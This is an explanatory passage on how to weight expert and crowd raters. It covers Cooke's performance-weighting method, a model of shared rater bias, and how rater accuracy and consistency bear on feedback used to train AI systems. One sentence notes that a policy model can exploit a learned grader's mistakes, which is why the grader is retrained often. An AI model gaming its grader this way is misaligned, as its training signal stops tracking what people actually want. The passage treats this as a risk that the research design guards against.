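The most important dispute is whether good results on test questions carry over to the questions people care about. Robert Clemen raised the issue in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). In a reply, Cooke (2008) called it Clemen's most important point and summarised it as the view that performance weights have no significant advantage beyond the test questions. The later results count against that view, but they come from test questions that the researchers had set aside, not from the real questions. Colson and Cooke acknowledge in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that a true test is rarely possible.

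The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those eight received all of the weight with some sets and none with others.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, tested performance weighting on predictions that 58 people had made about the Great Barrier Reef. Across eight groups, the median combined score was 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 and 0.60 with the two versions that choose the best cutoff. But in some groups, those versions gave best guesses that were less accurate than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues conclude that improvement isn't guaranteed.

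They also point out that an expert whose middle number was exactly right on nine questions out of ten could get a failing calibration score, because the method counts an exact hit as falling in the second interval, which should contain only 45% of the answers. Cooke designed the score to find people who judge their own uncertainty well, and they aren't always the people with the best single guesses. A developer should therefore choose a score that matches what its raters will do.

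### When raters share a bias

Testing raters one at a time can still produce a poor panel, because members of a group may share a bias. Suppose each rater's error has two parts: a bias b that is the same for everyone in the group, and a random personal error with variance s². Averaging n raters shrinks the personal errors but leaves the bias, so the expected squared error of the average is

b² + s²/n

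In an invented example, specialists learned from the same textbooks and have bias b = 0.6 and spread s = 0.5. Front-line staff have less bias but differ more from one another, with b = 0.2 and s = 1.2.

| Number of raters | Squared error, specialists | Squared error, front-line staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Very many | 0.36 | 0.04 |

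A single specialist is much more accurate than a single front-line rater, but in panels of four or more, front-line raters are more accurate. A developer that tested candidates individually and hired the ten best would probably hire specialists and get about twice the error of a front-line panel. It would do better to also test the average of a whole panel, as Cooke's method tests the combined forecast.

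Mixing the groups helps only if their biases differ enough. With five raters of each kind, personal errors contribute 0.08 to the squared error. If the groups err in opposite directions, their biases partly cancel and the total is 0.12, lower than for either group alone. If they err in the same direction, the total is 0.24, higher than for ten front-line raters. Combining nurses' and physicians' predictions slightly improved accuracy in the Dutch intensive care study, but a developer can't assume that mixing groups will always help.

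Agreement among raters can't reveal a shared bias. Subtracting one specialist's answer from another's cancels the bias they share and leaves only the difference between their personal errors. The specialists in the example would agree much more closely than the front-line staff would, and so look more reliable, even when their average was further from the truth. Comparing the two groups' averages would show that at least one group is biased, but not which one.

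A developer can use known answers to detect the bias and sometimes to correct it. If the specialists' bias were the same on every question, the developer could subtract it, and ten specialists would then have a squared error of only 0.025. But biases are rarely that uniform. The European intensive care staff, for example, were too pessimistic mainly about the sickest patients, so a correction would have to depend on how ill the patient was.

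### Measured accuracy in AI training

Most raters of AI answers pick the better of two or say yes or no, so Cooke's three-number format doesn't fit. Likelihood ratios can be used to weight their votes instead. Suppose test items show that one rater is right 90% of the time and five others are right 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Her vote multiplies the odds in favor of her choice by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each of the others' votes multiplies the odds in favor of their choice by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If all five agree, their votes together multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. So if the five all disagree with her, she is still slightly more likely to be right, though a majority vote would overrule her. This assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent. If the five share a bias, their votes should count for even less.

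A rater's accuracy may also depend on the topic. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, pointed out that the training methods of the time treated all feedback as if it came from one person. They trained simulated machines to balance a pole and to walk, using comparisons from four artificial teachers, each reliable on only some kinds of movement. Sending each comparison to the most reliable teacher, rather than a random one, raised the average score from 259 to 890 for walking and from 396 to 756 for balancing. The balancing scores varied too much for five runs to establish that the method improved balancing.

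The teachers were programs whose skills the researchers had set, so the experiment shows how much a developer could gain by knowing each rater's strengths, but not how to discover them. No teacher was reliable when comparing two very different movements, so it also matters which answers a developer asks raters to compare.

Some researchers have tried to screen raters without an answer key by checking their consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied 100 people who had rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts.

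The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, but this doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm on average. Part of that gap could be an artefact, because a rater who gives nearly everything 100 will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks miss raters who misunderstand a criterion the same way every time. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters improves the reward model.

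In the bias model, such a filter could raise the error of a ten-person panel from 0.18 to 0.39. This would happen if the front-line staff's large personal errors came from inconsistency, because the filter would then remove the staff and keep the specialists. Inconsistency is more useful as a warning that a question is unclear or that a rater has no real opinion about it.

Good raters are scarce, so developers also want to get more out of each judgment. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had an expert score a sample of a model's answers and write comments on them. They trained a smaller grader to imitate those assessments and used it to train the model. Every few hundred steps, the expert assessed new answers and the researchers retrained the grader, so the model had less chance to exploit the grader's mistakes.

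For planning AI safety experiments, this method achieved all the improvement of training directly on the expert's scores, with a tenth as many expert assessments. For short stories, it achieved about 80% of the improvement with as few as a twentieth of the assessments. The comments were important, since a grader that learned from scores alone became unreliable within 200 steps of training.

These experiments used a stronger AI model as the "expert", so they don't show how well the method would work with people, who get tired and change their minds. Even the lighter versions of the method started with about 3,000 assessments. At an hour each, as in GDPval, those would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. A company with a panel of professionals could manage that. But if one person supplied all the assessments, that person's bias would affect every grade, however many answers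 the grader scored.

### Slow outcomes and missing answer keys

A developer that can't wait for outcomes can test raters on old cases. Hanea and Nane consider predictions the best test questions, but accept questions about past events from the same field. The hospital could take charts from three years ago, hide what happened next, and ask the professor and the nurse to predict it. That test would be fair for a job that involves reading notes, but unfair to the nurse if the job were to predict what will happen to patients she can see and hear. To measure the value of her proximity, the hospital would have to record her predictions on the ward and wait for the outcomes.

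Short tests are also unreliable. On 20 yes-or-no items, a rater who is right 80% of the time will quite often score no better than one who is right 70% of the time. Clearly distinguishing a gap of that size from chance takes about 300 items per rater. Cooke's panels rarely get close to that many. The original advice was to use eight to ten test questions, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. According to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, scientific panels don't have thousands of experts and years of data. AI companies are better placed, because their raters make judgments all day. A company could mix a few items with known answers into each day's work, and replace them often enough that raters don't learn to recognise them.

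Even when a question about values has no answer key, a developer may be able to test predictions of what people think. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, collected answers from 39 people in Thailand to 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with older relatives. They used some people's answers to predict the spread of answers among the others. When answers were on a five-point scale, a model that had learned how to combine them predicted as well as simple averaging with 44% fewer people. With yes-or-no answers, the model had almost no advantage.

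This approach could help a developer predict how many people would find an AI answer offensive, since the developer can check the prediction by asking more people. The approach can't settle questions that are for the public to decide, such as whether an AI system should ever advise stopping a patient's treatment.
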